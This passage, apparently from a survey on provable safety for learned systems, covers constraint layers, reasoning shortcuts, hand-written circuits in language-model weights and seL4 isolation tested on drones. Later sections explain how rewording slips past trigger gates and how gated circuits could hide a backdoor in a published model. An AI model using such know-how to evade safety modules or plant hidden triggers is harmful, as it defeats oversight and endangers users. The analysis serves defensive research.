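CCN+, one of the methods behind the package, puts the labels in a fixed order. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains that a compiler rewrites each rule as an instruction for whichever of its labels comes last, and the layer then adjusts the labels one at a time. If the network gives high scores to both "red" and "green", the layer keeps the score of the label that comes first and lowers the other. The order can therefore determine whether an ambiguous light counts as red or green, so a cautious engineer would put red first.

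Researchers have applied the approach beyond road scenes. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends semantic probabilistic layers to algebraic constraints. Chiatti and colleagues note that similar methods make language models produce text that follows a required grammar.

### What the rules did to road-scene labels

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured how often networks break such rules when nothing enforces them. It added 243 logical constraints to a dataset of 22 driving videos in which people had marked each road user and traffic light with some of 41 labels. Most constraints forbid a pair of labels from applying to the same object, such as red and green for one traffic light. Together, the constraints permit about 5 million label combinations, roughly one in 440,000 of those possible.

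The researchers trained six video-recognition networks on the data. More than 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one constraint, regardless of the score required to count a label as present. The problem was probably less serious than this figure suggests, because many violations may have been missing labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two constraints, since every box must contain something and almost everything must have a location, and the average prediction also broke about two. But all six networks also produced real contradictions, including labeling a light both red and green.

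A solver corrected the outputs by finding the minimal set of label changes that satisfies every constraint, which took about a thousandth of a second at most. The results for RCGRU, the most accurate of the six networks, show the effect of this correction separately from that of a penalty during training. The accuracy score, out of 100, reflects both finding the objects and labelling them correctly.

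| Version of the network | Accuracy | Predictions that break a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Penalty during training | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 30.56 | None |
| Correction that prefers to change unreliable labels | 30.78 | None |
| Penalty and reliability-based correction | 31.81 | None |

The penalty produced almost all of the accuracy gain, but only the correction guaranteed that the outputs followed the rules. Correcting the outputs by changing the fewest labels made all six networks slightly less accurate, presumably because it often changed a correct label to agree with a wrong one. The reliability-based correction never lowered accuracy on this task. Someone had to write the rules, but Giunchiglia and colleagues considered that effort negligible compared with annotating the videos. Stoian and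 colleagues report a larger gain on the same data, from 28.8 to 30.3, when the network is trained with the rule-enforcing layer in place.

The constraints describe which scenes are possible, not which are safe, so a prediction that labels a red light as green can satisfy all 243 of them. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some of the human annotations violated it.

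### Larger rules

Enforcement matters more when one wrong label makes the whole answer invalid. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) tested this on maps from the game Warcraft II, where a network must use an image of the terrain to mark the easiest path from one corner to the other. On maps 12 squares wide, an ordinary network drew a connected path 62.5% of the time. CCN+ always did, but semantic probabilistic layers exceeded the time limit of five seconds per training example. On maps 30 squares wide, CCN+ also exceeded the limit, and the ordinary network drew a connected path only 6.4% of the time.

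The researchers' own layer, CASPER, always produced a valid path on both sizes. It fixes the labels in order, giving each the highest-scoring value that the earlier choices allow. Before the layer processes any images, a compiler derives extra rules so that no early choice can leave a later label without a permitted value. Synthesizing a reinforcement-learning shield removes dead ends for the same reason. Compilation time can grow exponentially with the number of earlier labels that constrain a single label, so some sets of rules will remain impractical to compile.

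A valid path isn't necessarily optimal, and on the larger maps only 12.1% of CASPER's paths were, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary network. Because the layer sets one label at a time, it can also miss a valid path that the network's scores favour overall. Unlike in ROAD-R, almost all the benefit came from enforcing the rules at the output. Adding CASPER to an already trained network gave the optimal path on 78.3% of the smaller maps, against 78.7% when the network also trained with it. Training with the layer and then removing it gave only 57.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's 59.7%.

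### The right decision from the wrong concepts

All these layers rely on the network's "pedestrian" output meaning a pedestrian. In ROAD-R, people had labelled every concept, so the network could learn each meaning from examples. Concept labels are expensive, however, and developers often train the whole system only on the correct decisions, such as "stop" or "go". "Pedestrian" is then just the name of one of the network's outputs, and only the rule connects that output to people during training.

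Suppose the network with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" has learned the two concepts the wrong way round. An engineer later installs it in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | What the network reports | Decision under the first rule | Decision in the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
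| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop (correct) | Stop (should go) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (should stop) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) | Stop (correct) |

Every decision under the first rule is correct, so nothing in the training data would correct the network. More data wouldn't help, because the table already covers every possible scene. In the ambulance, the logic applies a correct rule correctly, but the vehicle still drives at a pedestrian.

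Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, who use this example, call the problem a *reasoning shortcut*. It can occur whenever the rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong concepts, and *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) notes that this is true of many different architectures. Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the shortcuts. Let g be the concepts really present in a scene, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the decision that the rule derives from them. Then:

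number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every training scene g) − 1

The subtraction removes the intended map, in which the network labels every scene correctly. In the driving example, the network must label a clear road as clear, but it can label each of the three "stop" scenes as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. The count assumes the network is flexible enough to learn any of these maps.

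A shortcut does no harm if the car only ever uses the first rule and nobody relies on its explanations. In other cases, it can undermine a proof. Suppose engineers prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the proof is sound but doesn't protect pedestrians. In the four-term bound on harm, this error counts as a wrong reading of the world. Unlike the misjudged collision in the Cruise crash, a swapped concept is wrong every time, and tests that check only the car's decisions will never reveal it.

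### How often networks take the shortcut

The 2023 experiments began with a network that adds two handwritten digits. The training data label each pair only with its sum. If the only training examples were 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, the network could read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 and still get both sums right. Given two 4s, it would then answer 10 instead of 8.

Marconato and colleagues first trained on all 100 pairs of digits. Of the networks that learned to add almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When they made the system read each digit separately with the same network, none learned a shortcut. Such a network must give two identical digits the same value, so if two 7s have to add up to 14, it must read each one as a 7.

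This remedy failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The networks could then swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still add correctly. The researchers also tested BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes in which the system derives four possible actions from 21 yes-or-no concepts. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that the system finds.

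| Task and method | Sums or driving decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sums from 16 pairs, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Sums from 16 pairs, penalty during training | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| BDD-OIA, concepts trained from labels alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The second system got almost every sum right but recognised almost none of the digits. The BDD-OIA results are less extreme and harder to interpret. Training on decisions alone gave a concept score of 39.4, but networks trained with concept labels reached only about 60 on the same images, so shortcuts may not have caused all the errors. The gap of about 21 points is a better estimate of what was lost by training on decisions alone.

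The systems with better concepts also made slightly worse driving decisions. A network without concept labels can use its 21 outputs for whatever helps it predict the action, and labels restrict how it can use them. Some of the labels were also poor, particularly those for turning left. A developer who chose the system with the best decision score would have picked one with unreliable concepts.

### Remedies and what they cost

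Labelling every concept in a complete set of training scenes leaves only the intended meanings, but developers hoped to avoid that work. A smaller effort may not be enough. On the 16-pair sums, concept labels alone left two of the three methods with concept scores below 1. Adding a term that encourages the network to use all the digits equally raised those two scores to 88.0 and 98.6, but the third method reached only 41.5. The extra term may also conflict with the data, because real concepts are rarely equally common.

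Training a network on several tasks at once can teach it the right concepts without any concept labels. When Marconato and colleagues trained networks on a small set of digit pairs, those that learned only sums scored zero on concepts, while those that learned sums and products together scored between 98.3 and 99.8. The product can distinguish pairs that have the same sum. For example, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 3 and 3, but only 2 and 4 multiply to 8.

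The same idea helps in the driving example. If the training data also include correct decisions under the ambulance rule, the network must report a lone red light correctly. It must also report a pedestrian whenever one is present, though in those cases it can still be wrong about the red light. Four maps remain, one of them correct, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3, and none of the three misses a pedestrian. This requires collecting correct decisions for a second task that uses the same concepts in a different way. A third task that depended only on the red light would remove the last three shortcuts, but its answers would amount to labels for that concept.

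Changing the network's structure, as with the separately read digits, takes little extra work but requires inputs that divide into independent parts. Digits on a page can be separated this way, but a street scene has no separate image for each concept. The researchers also tried making the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, to prevent it from merging different ones. This needs a second network and is difficult for complex images. Reconstruction alone didn't improve the concepts on the 16-pair sums.

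An *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task, can reveal a shortcut without removing it. Suppose one network has the intended concepts and another has them swapped. When only a pedestrian is present, their average gives a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". The first rule still gives a probability of 1 to stopping, but the ambulance rule now gives equal probabilities to stopping and going. The system can treat this split as a warning and stop or ask a person. Marconato and colleagues explain that for probabilistic methods such as DeepProbLog, mixtures of shortcuts reveal which concepts the training data leave ambiguous. However, engineers have to train and run several networks, and if all of them learn the same shortcut, the average will assign high probability to the wrong concepts.

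### When shortcuts can be ruled out

Recent theory offers a way to check for the problem before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, under which a network that predicts the decisions as well as possible must have learned the intended concepts if the count of shortcuts is zero. The theorem also requires that the system can't gain by hedging between concept combinations that lead to different decisions, which holds for DeepProbLog. A 2025 paper by He and Li treats the possible meanings as solutions to a set of constraints, which come from the rules and the training decisions. If there is exactly one solution, the network can learn the right concepts. If there are several, the amount by which they disagree determines how wrong the concepts can be.

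*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura et al., 2026) shows that swapping each pair of concepts and checking whether any decision changes is not enough to rule out shortcuts, because a longer cycle of exchanges may still preserve every answer. Suppose a network has to learn the three hand shapes in rock-paper-scissors from records of who won. Swapping any two shapes would get some results wrong, but if the network calls rock "paper", paper "scissors" and scissors "rock", every result is still correct. Takemura and colleagues therefore use a solver to search exhaustively for shortcuts, and a second algorithm adds constraints until none remain. Somebody still has to check that the added constraints are true of the world.

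These theorems assume that the rules are correct and that each image determines its concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues' result also assumes unlimited data. Even then, a zero count is hard to achieve when there are many more concept combinations than decisions. The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA allow about 2 million combinations, and its four actions allow 16. The safety rules exclude some combinations of both concepts and actions, but many different scenes still lead to the same actions. In practice, developers of such a system need at least some images with concept labels, if only to test whether the network's "pedestrian" concept corresponds to actual pedestrians.

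## Circuits written directly into a language model's weights

Long multiplication, unlike recognising a pedestrian, has an exact procedure. Small language models, which learned arithmetic from examples in text, still get it wrong. The usual remedy is to let the model call a calculator, but some researchers have instead built the procedure into the model by setting its weights directly.

### From RASP to a computer in the weights

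Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or digits), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention steps copy information from one token's list to another's. Feed-forward steps transform each list separately.

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose instructions match these steps. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of operation. "Select" scores how well each position matches the current one, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, weighted by the scores, and an element-wise operation applies a function at each position. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles a RASP program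 into the weights of a small transformer. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), Tracr was built to produce networks with known mechanisms, so that researchers could use them to test methods for interpreting trained networks.

To see how weights can carry out a program, suppose a network receives the input "7 + 5 =" and must produce the last digit of the sum.

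1. Each token's list contains its position and, for a digit, its value.
2. At "=", an attention head gives a score of 30 to the token three places back and 0 to the others. Attention turns scores into shares using exponentials, so the first token gets all but about three ten-trillionths of the total. The head therefore copies the value 7 almost exactly, and a second head fetches the 5.
3. The feed-forward layer adds them to get s = 12 and uses two neurons to find the carry: max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10) = 3 − 2 = 1. For any sum below 10, both neurons output zero and there is no carry.
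4. The last digit is s − 10 × carry = 2.

*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) uses the same pair of neurons to test whether a whole number has reached a threshold. With enough of these fetches and tests, a transformer can run any program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a transformer that runs in a loop and takes both its instructions and its memory as input.

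In March 2026, Christos Tzamos and others at the AI company Percepta built a much faster version. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) describe a computer inside a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps. The weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, and the transformer receives the program as tokens. *Loom* (2026), which presents a related design, gives the interpreter's size as seven layers with 36 numbers per token. Like Tracr's networks, the interpreter is a dedicated machine that cannot hold a conversation. Papers from November 2026 put circuits into conversational models.

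### Twenty-digit multiplication behind a gate

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, gave an AI agent access to the weights of two small conversational models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, had to add exact multiplication without training the model. It could insert new attention heads and neurons into existing layers, each group behind a gate:

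new output = old output + g × (output of the added group)

The gate g is a number that the layer computes from the token's list. It is exactly zero on ordinary text, so the added group contributes nothing. It opens when the prompt has the form "What is a × b? Reply with only the final number." One finished module adds 100 heads and 6,252 neurons to the first 12 of Qwen's 28 layers without changing any of Qwen's original weights.

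The agent could run the model only on factors of up to six digits, in at most 50 batches. For longer factors, it could request one accuracy score per length but never saw the multiplication problems themselves. In nine of the ten sessions, every score it requested was 100%. In the other session, accuracy was between 52% and 94% for lengths from 14 to 20 digits, and the agent revised its module.

The final test used new problems with factors of up to 20 digits. On the longer lengths, which the agent had never run, the modules scored 100% in both models. Without a module, Qwen scored 0.3% on these lengths, even when it reasoned step by step. Rivadeneira Quintero also fine-tuned each model on 25,600 practice examples with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. The fine-tuned models scored 1.3% and 2.1% on the same lengths. LoRA is a weak baseline here because other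 training methods generalize better to longer numbers. The agent also had a manual that recorded a working design from earlier sessions, so the result mostly shows that the agent can reliably implement a known algorithm. For two other tasks, following directions and evaluating logical expressions, the manual had no design. The agent still produced a module in 17 of 20 sessions, and these modules averaged 100% on new problems in the standard format.

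The modules had almost no effect on the models' behavior outside their target tasks. Rivadeneira Quintero put five of them in Qwen and four in Gemma, then ran both modified models on 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. At every position, the probabilities for the next token were identical to those of the unmodified model at the same numerical precision. The answers to 15,845 questions from other tests were also the same. Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of a Qwen model with over four times as many parameters. The whole gain came from the six tasks the modules were written for.

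Four of the 45 modules had side effects, and the worst changed the most probable next token at about 44 in every 10,000 positions. A successful session typically took four and a half hours, and five of the 50 sessions ran out of time after twelve hours. Agents are also not yet dependable at this kind of work. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that leading models could write small control policies as weights but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

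### Additions with long carries

The agent also wrote ten addition modules, which scored 100% on every length up to 30 digits. But all ten can fail on certain sums, a flaw the agent described in its reports.

A language model writes the leftmost digit of its answer first, so the module has to work out the carries before the model writes anything. A column produces a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and passes on a carry from its right if they add up to exactly 9. In 444,444,444 + 555,555,556, the last column produces a carry that passes through the other eight, and the answer is 1,000,000,000. Each module checks only a limited number of columns to the right, so a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9, depending on the module, can produce a wrong answer.

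Random testing is poor at finding this flaw. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so five given columns all do so in one sum out of 100,000. The test had 100 sums of each length, 3,000 in total, so it had only about a one-in-four chance of containing even one run of five such columns. A run of eight would almost never come up. Like the toy Pong tree, the modules got a perfect test score despite a flaw. Addition has a complete and uncontroversial specification, so an attempt to prove the modules correct for all 30-digit sums would have exposed it.

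### Why normalisation obstructs exact logic

The carry neurons in the "7 + 5" example work only if the sum 12 reaches them as 12. In a modern language model it doesn't, because the model rescales each token's list before every attention or feed-forward step. In simplified form, it multiplies each number x in the list by

λ = 1/√(mean of the squares of all the numbers in the list)

This normalisation keeps values in a manageable range during training. But λ depends on every other number in the list, and most of those relate to language rather than to the sum. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that λ varies more than 250-fold. The 12 becomes 6 if λ is 0.5 and 0.6 if λ is 0.05, and the carry neurons output zero in both cases. Tracr's compiled transformers don't have this problem because they have no normalisation.

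Part of the solution is to store a reference value of 1 next to the sum. Normalisation scales both by the same factor, so their ratio is still 12 (6 ÷ 0.5 or 0.6 ÷ 0.05). The circuit then has to divide, but a feed-forward layer has no division operation. In the models Sah used, these layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and they cannot add a constant. As the scaling factor λ approaches zero, the layer's output therefore shrinks towards zero at least as fast as λ². Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can output 1 for a carry and 0 otherwise at every scale.

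Sah's circuit instead uses neurons tuned to a series of scales, each about 1.7 times the one before. When λ changes, different neurons respond, but their total stays almost the same and gives the ratio. In exact arithmetic, the spacing between scales adds an error of less than seven parts in a million. When Sah tuned the neurons to a single scale, accuracy on sums, differences and products fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen 3.5 4B.

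Normalisation also lets the circuit disturb the language model. Sah gives the circuit its own storage by lengthening each token's list of numbers, from 2,560 to 3,700 in Granite. The average inside λ then covers more numbers, so the original ones are too large after normalisation. Multiplying them by √(2,560/3,700), or about 0.83, corrects this. Without the correction, accuracy on a set of school science questions dropped by 19 points in Granite and by 54 in Qwen.

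### Proved in 32 bits, measured in 16

Computers round numbers, and language models usually run in a coarse format to save memory. Chawla and Dhiman point out that one common choice, the 16-bit format bfloat16, represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but not every larger one. Sah's circuit places its carry thresholds halfway between whole numbers, for instance at 9.5, so a carry is certain to be right only if the accumulated error stays below 0.5. For column values up to 81, the worst cases are:

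| Number format | Largest possible error | Are the carries exact? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Below 0.15 | Proved |
| bfloat16 | 1.43 | Not proved; 99.17% of Granite's results and 100% of Qwen's were right in 1,200 tests |

Qwen got every test result right in bfloat16, but it could still fail on an untested input. Granite got ten results wrong. To fix this, Sah runs only the circuit, less than 0.06% of the weights, in 32 bits and leaves the rest of the model in 16. Both models then got all the test results right. The proof is a conventional mathematical one that no proof checker has verified, and it covers the carries, not the whole path from the user's question to the printed answer.

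The required numerical precision depends on the circuit. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a tiny multiplier that needs 64-bit numbers and fails with 32-bit ones. Rivadeneira Quintero's modules do their exact steps in 64 bits, but their results can still depend on the hardware. On a laptop's graphics processor, three of the five Qwen multiplication modules returned the unmodified model's wrong answer to a problem that all five had solved on the original hardware. The trusted base for a circuit in the weights therefore includes the number format, the processor and the software that runs the model.

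Chawla and Dhiman avoided large numbers by training a small story generator under restrictions that keep every intermediate value within bfloat16's exact range. They then compiled it into a larger Qwen model. In the runs they tested, the compiled version produced exactly the same characters as the standalone one. The generator predicted text less well than another small story generator (1.145 bits per character against 0.894, where lower is better), though the two models differ in other ways. Exact execution does not guarantee anything about the stories, because the compiled circuit reproduces a learned component.

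### When the circuit runs, and who reads its answer

A module in the weights interfaces with the learned model through the trigger that opens its gate and the result it returns.

Rivadeneira Quintero's triggers depend on a fixed template. One addition module checks that the word "Reply" is at a particular distance from the start of the answer. Rewording can defeat such a trigger. An early module tracked which person holds which object after a series of swaps. It was exact when only the names, objects or single words changed, but when the sentences had a different structure, it scored 31% with three objects, compared with 33% for guessing.

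For the next round, the manual told the agent what kinds of rewording to expect, and the tests used only those kinds. Of the 35 modules that Rivadeneira Quintero tested on reworded reasoning tasks, 29 scored 100%. The worst scored 76.8%, on puzzles with seven objects. The combined Gemma model scored 78.3% on reworded directions. It scored 100% when the walker always faced forward, but only 57.7% when the instructions included turns. Fine-tuning was even more fragile, and the LoRA version of Qwen scored 28.5% on the reworded seven-object puzzles.

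A gate can also open too often. One development module had a gate that opened on every newline, which broke the tracking module in the same model. After that, a module could be combined with others only if it didn't change their answers to their practice problems. In Gemma, no multiplication module met this requirement when combined with the tracking modules.

Sah's circuits recognise arithmetic in the middle of a sentence, and none of 11,134 texts outside their intended domain activated them. But they miss some sums, such as "888+-25=", because the two signs form a single token.

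Granite can give a wrong answer even when the circuit computes the right number. Granite normally reads numbers in groups of up to three digits, but the first version of Sah's circuit wrote them one digit at a time. On 60 school word problems, Granite's accuracy fell from 68% to 37%. The circuit had computed the right number in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, but Granite had misread the separate digits, sometimes as decimals. When the circuit wrote its results in the usual groups, accuracy recovered to 70%. Granite also sometimes adds a decimal point and more digits after the circuit has finished, so only 87% of its complete answers to bare sums were right.

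Better arithmetic also does little for practical problems. On GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, Rivadeneira Quintero calculated that even a perfect calculator for sums and differences would raise Qwen's score only from 23.5% to 28.25%. The addition modules would raise it less, because word problems don't match their template. Sah's circuits raised scores on the full set of 1,319 ordinary word problems by about one percentage point. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right calculation, which the learned model still has to do.

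### What a rule about meaning would need

None of these modules enforces a safety rule. They compute answers to particular kinds of questions and leave the model's other behavior unchanged, including anything harmful. On Sah's safety prompts, the models refused every harmful request before and after the change, which shows only that the circuits did not interfere with refusals the models had already learned.

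Suppose a developer wanted to write the rule "never help anyone poison a person" into the weights. The circuit would have to recognise a request for such help in any wording or language, even if it were spread over several messages. Checking for a word at a fixed distance would not be enough. No program for recognising such requests exists, and writing weights works badly without one.

Goworek and colleagues tested how well GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small networks in a single reply, without running any code. For the game Breakout, which a few rules can play well, its networks scored 514, 550 and 307 points. One was so close to an ordinary program that two models independently translated it into Python that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. For recognising handwritten digits, where no simple program exists, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each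 image with the average image of every digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%.

Replacing learned parts of a language model with programs also makes the model perform worse. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, generated Python programs that imitate attention heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16% on average in the best case.

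The trigger would therefore have to be learned. *GAVEL* (2026) comes closest to a rule about meaning. Its users write logical rules over concepts such as "threaten", "masquerade as human" and "payment tools". The system detects these concepts in the model's internal activity over a stretch of recent tokens. When a rule's condition holds, the system can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared response, or steer its activity. People can read and edit the rules, but the rules fail if a detector has learned the wrong concept, as with a perception network. Chawla and Dhiman's story circuit also has a learned trigger. A separate program prompts the larger model to judge whether the user wants a story, and runs the circuit if "yes" scores higher than "no".

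Other researchers edit a model's weights to change what it refuses, without writing a rule. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) finds the part of a model responsible for refusing and adjusts only the weights there, so that the model refuses selected kinds of request. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) doubles the strength of the attention heads most involved in detecting and refusing harmful requests. Both methods strengthen behaviour that came from training, so they can make refusals more frequent but cannot guarantee that the model will refuse a given request.

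A safety rule would also need a different kind of gate. When a multiplication gate fails to open, the user gets the old model's wrong number. If a safety module's gate failed to open, the user would get the old model with no rule at all, so the design fails open. In the four-term bound on harm, a missed trigger is an action that bypasses the compiled part. If a gate caught 76.8% of rewordings, the worst module's score, someone who tried ten independent wordings would have a 93% chance of getting past it at least once. A gate that opened for every request it couldn't recognise as harmless would fail closed, but it would interfere with a lot of ordinary text and so lose the modules' main advantage.

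The module's effect would also have to last. It could force the first word of a refusal, but the learned model would still write what comes next, just as Granite adds decimals to a finished sum. To prevent this, the module would have to control every later token. A monitor outside the model can block a response or a tool call without overriding the model's other layers.

Sah warns that attackers could use the same gates to hide a harmful circuit in a published model. The circuit would do nothing until its trigger appeared, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it. Inspecting the weights helps somewhat. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small language models, some of them poisoned. Astra identified the poisoned model in 17 of 20 runs, but never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

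### Whether a circuit survives later training

Developers fine-tune models repeatedly, so a compiled part would have to keep working after each round. Nobody seems to have tested whether the circuits in these papers would. Their design suggests that fine-tuning would be fairly unlikely to damage their own weights but could disrupt the inputs they receive from the rest of the model.

Training changes a weight according to how much it affects the error. While a gate is at zero, the weights behind it have no effect, so training on unrelated text would not change them unless the set-up also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as many do. This shrinking would slowly damage the circuit unless developers exempted it. Training would also change the rest of the model, including the layers that supply the module's digits and trigger. A gate that depends on a precise pattern in those layers could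 then stay shut when it should open, or open on ordinary text.

Sah's circuit might last longer, because it keeps its values in separate storage and already compensates for changes in scale. But it stays independent of the language model only while the weights between them are zero. Ordinary fine-tuning could change these weights, so developers would have to freeze them.

Training a compiled program can make it less exact. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) converted small programs into a form that gradient descent could adjust, then trained them to run faster. On a task that adds one to each number in a list, training found a version that wrote to several memory locations at once and ran faster than the researchers' best algorithm. Its confidence in the right output was 0.9, whereas the exact program's would have been 1. Training gave up some exactness for speed because the researchers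 counted 0.9 as correct.

Developers could also reinstall a circuit after each round of training. *WeightCode* (2026) keeps the program that constructed an edit, so engineers can rerun it on another compatible network, where it takes new measurements and computes new weights. For a second edit to the same network, a language model writes a new program, and checks show whether the earlier abilities still work. A fine-tuned model might count as compatible, but the checks only test examples, and engineers would have to redo any proof that relied on the old model's internal values.

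## Proved software underneath untrusted parts

Later training can disturb a circuit in a model's weights, but it doesn't alter the operating system the model runs on. The core of an operating system is its *kernel*, which allocates memory and processor time to other programs. A flaw in the kernel can let one program overwrite another, so a learned component could disable the monitor that guards it.

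Kernels suit formal proof better than most of the components described so far. A kernel's specification refers only to memory, messages and permissions, which the kernel can read exactly because they are all inside the computer. A car, by contrast, has to estimate the speed of the vehicle ahead.

### What researchers proved about seL4

The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, which keeps only the few functions that need full control of the processor. Drivers and file systems run on top of it as ordinary programs. A program can use a block of memory or send a message only if it holds a permission to do so. The kernel stores these permissions where no program can reach them, so no program can forge one. (The seL4 documentation calls them "capabilities", in a different sense from capability cost.)

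*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports that a proof checker has confirmed that the seL4 kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires. The checker has also confirmed that a program can change only what its permissions let it change, and can learn only what they let it read. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) adds that the machine code preserves the meaning of the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

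Suppose engineers put flight control in one partition of a computer and camera software in another, with no permission connecting them. The proof then guarantees that no program in the camera partition can change the flight software. Nobody has to inspect the camera software, which could be a neural network.

The proofs assume correct hardware and a correct start-up, and they apply only to particular configurations and processors. They don't cover timing channels, in which one program learns something from how long another takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, note that the verified kernel runs on a single processor core and that its proof leaves out direct memory access, which lets a device such as a disk controller write to memory without going through the processor. Engineers therefore need another way to stop such a device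 from writing into the wrong partition. They also have to assign permissions correctly, because seL4 will enforce the permissions it is given even if they let the camera software write to the flight controller's memory.

### The drone and the helicopter

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft. Researchers began with a commercial quadcopter and then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional security testers first found serious weaknesses in all the original vehicles. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the testers broke into the helicopter's systems within an hour.

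By the end, the researchers had replaced nearly all of the quadcopter's software and a large part of the helicopter's:

| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Rewritten in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors | Outer control loops, input and output rewritten; the rest kept |
| Operating system for flight control | eChronos, formally verified | VxWorks, a commercial system without such a proof |
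| Operating system for communications and cameras | seL4 | seL4 |
| Communication with the ground | Rewritten | Critical functions rewritten |
| Camera software | Unverified, in its own partition | Unverified, in its own partition |

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code were rewritten. Most of the rewritten code has a weaker guarantee than seL4. Ivory prevents a program from corrupting memory, but a program written in it can still calculate the wrong motor speed. The researchers also proved that the quadcopter discards any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller.

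The helicopter is a clearer example of how little of a system engineers need to replace. In the first phase, its engineers put seL4 underneath the existing mission software and its Linux operating system. They kept VxWorks on the flight computer because the hardware required it. They considered this acceptable because the seL4 computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

After each phase, the testers had six weeks to attack the new versions. They received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. In the second phase, they also got administrator access to the Linux partition with the camera software, so they could run anything there. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb any function needed for flight. They repeated the test on the helicopter in flight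 with two pilots on board, and again could not get out of the partition. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

The proofs assume a correct configuration and a suitable device. The testers could have shown either assumption to be false, so their failed six-week attack complements the proofs, though it wouldn't be strong evidence by itself. The trials excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, and no software can prevent an attacker from jamming the radio. In their final report, the testers found no breach of isolation in the verified components they assessed and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

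Cofer and colleagues also deliberately left a gap in the requirements by assuming that an authorised operator may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. The software therefore checks who sent a command but not whether the command is safe. In the third phase, the researchers added a partial check on behaviour, a geofence that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. They proved the helicopter's geofence correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malicious software loaded during maintenance nor a compromised camera module could take the helicopter outside the permitted area.

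### What the proofs cost before AI

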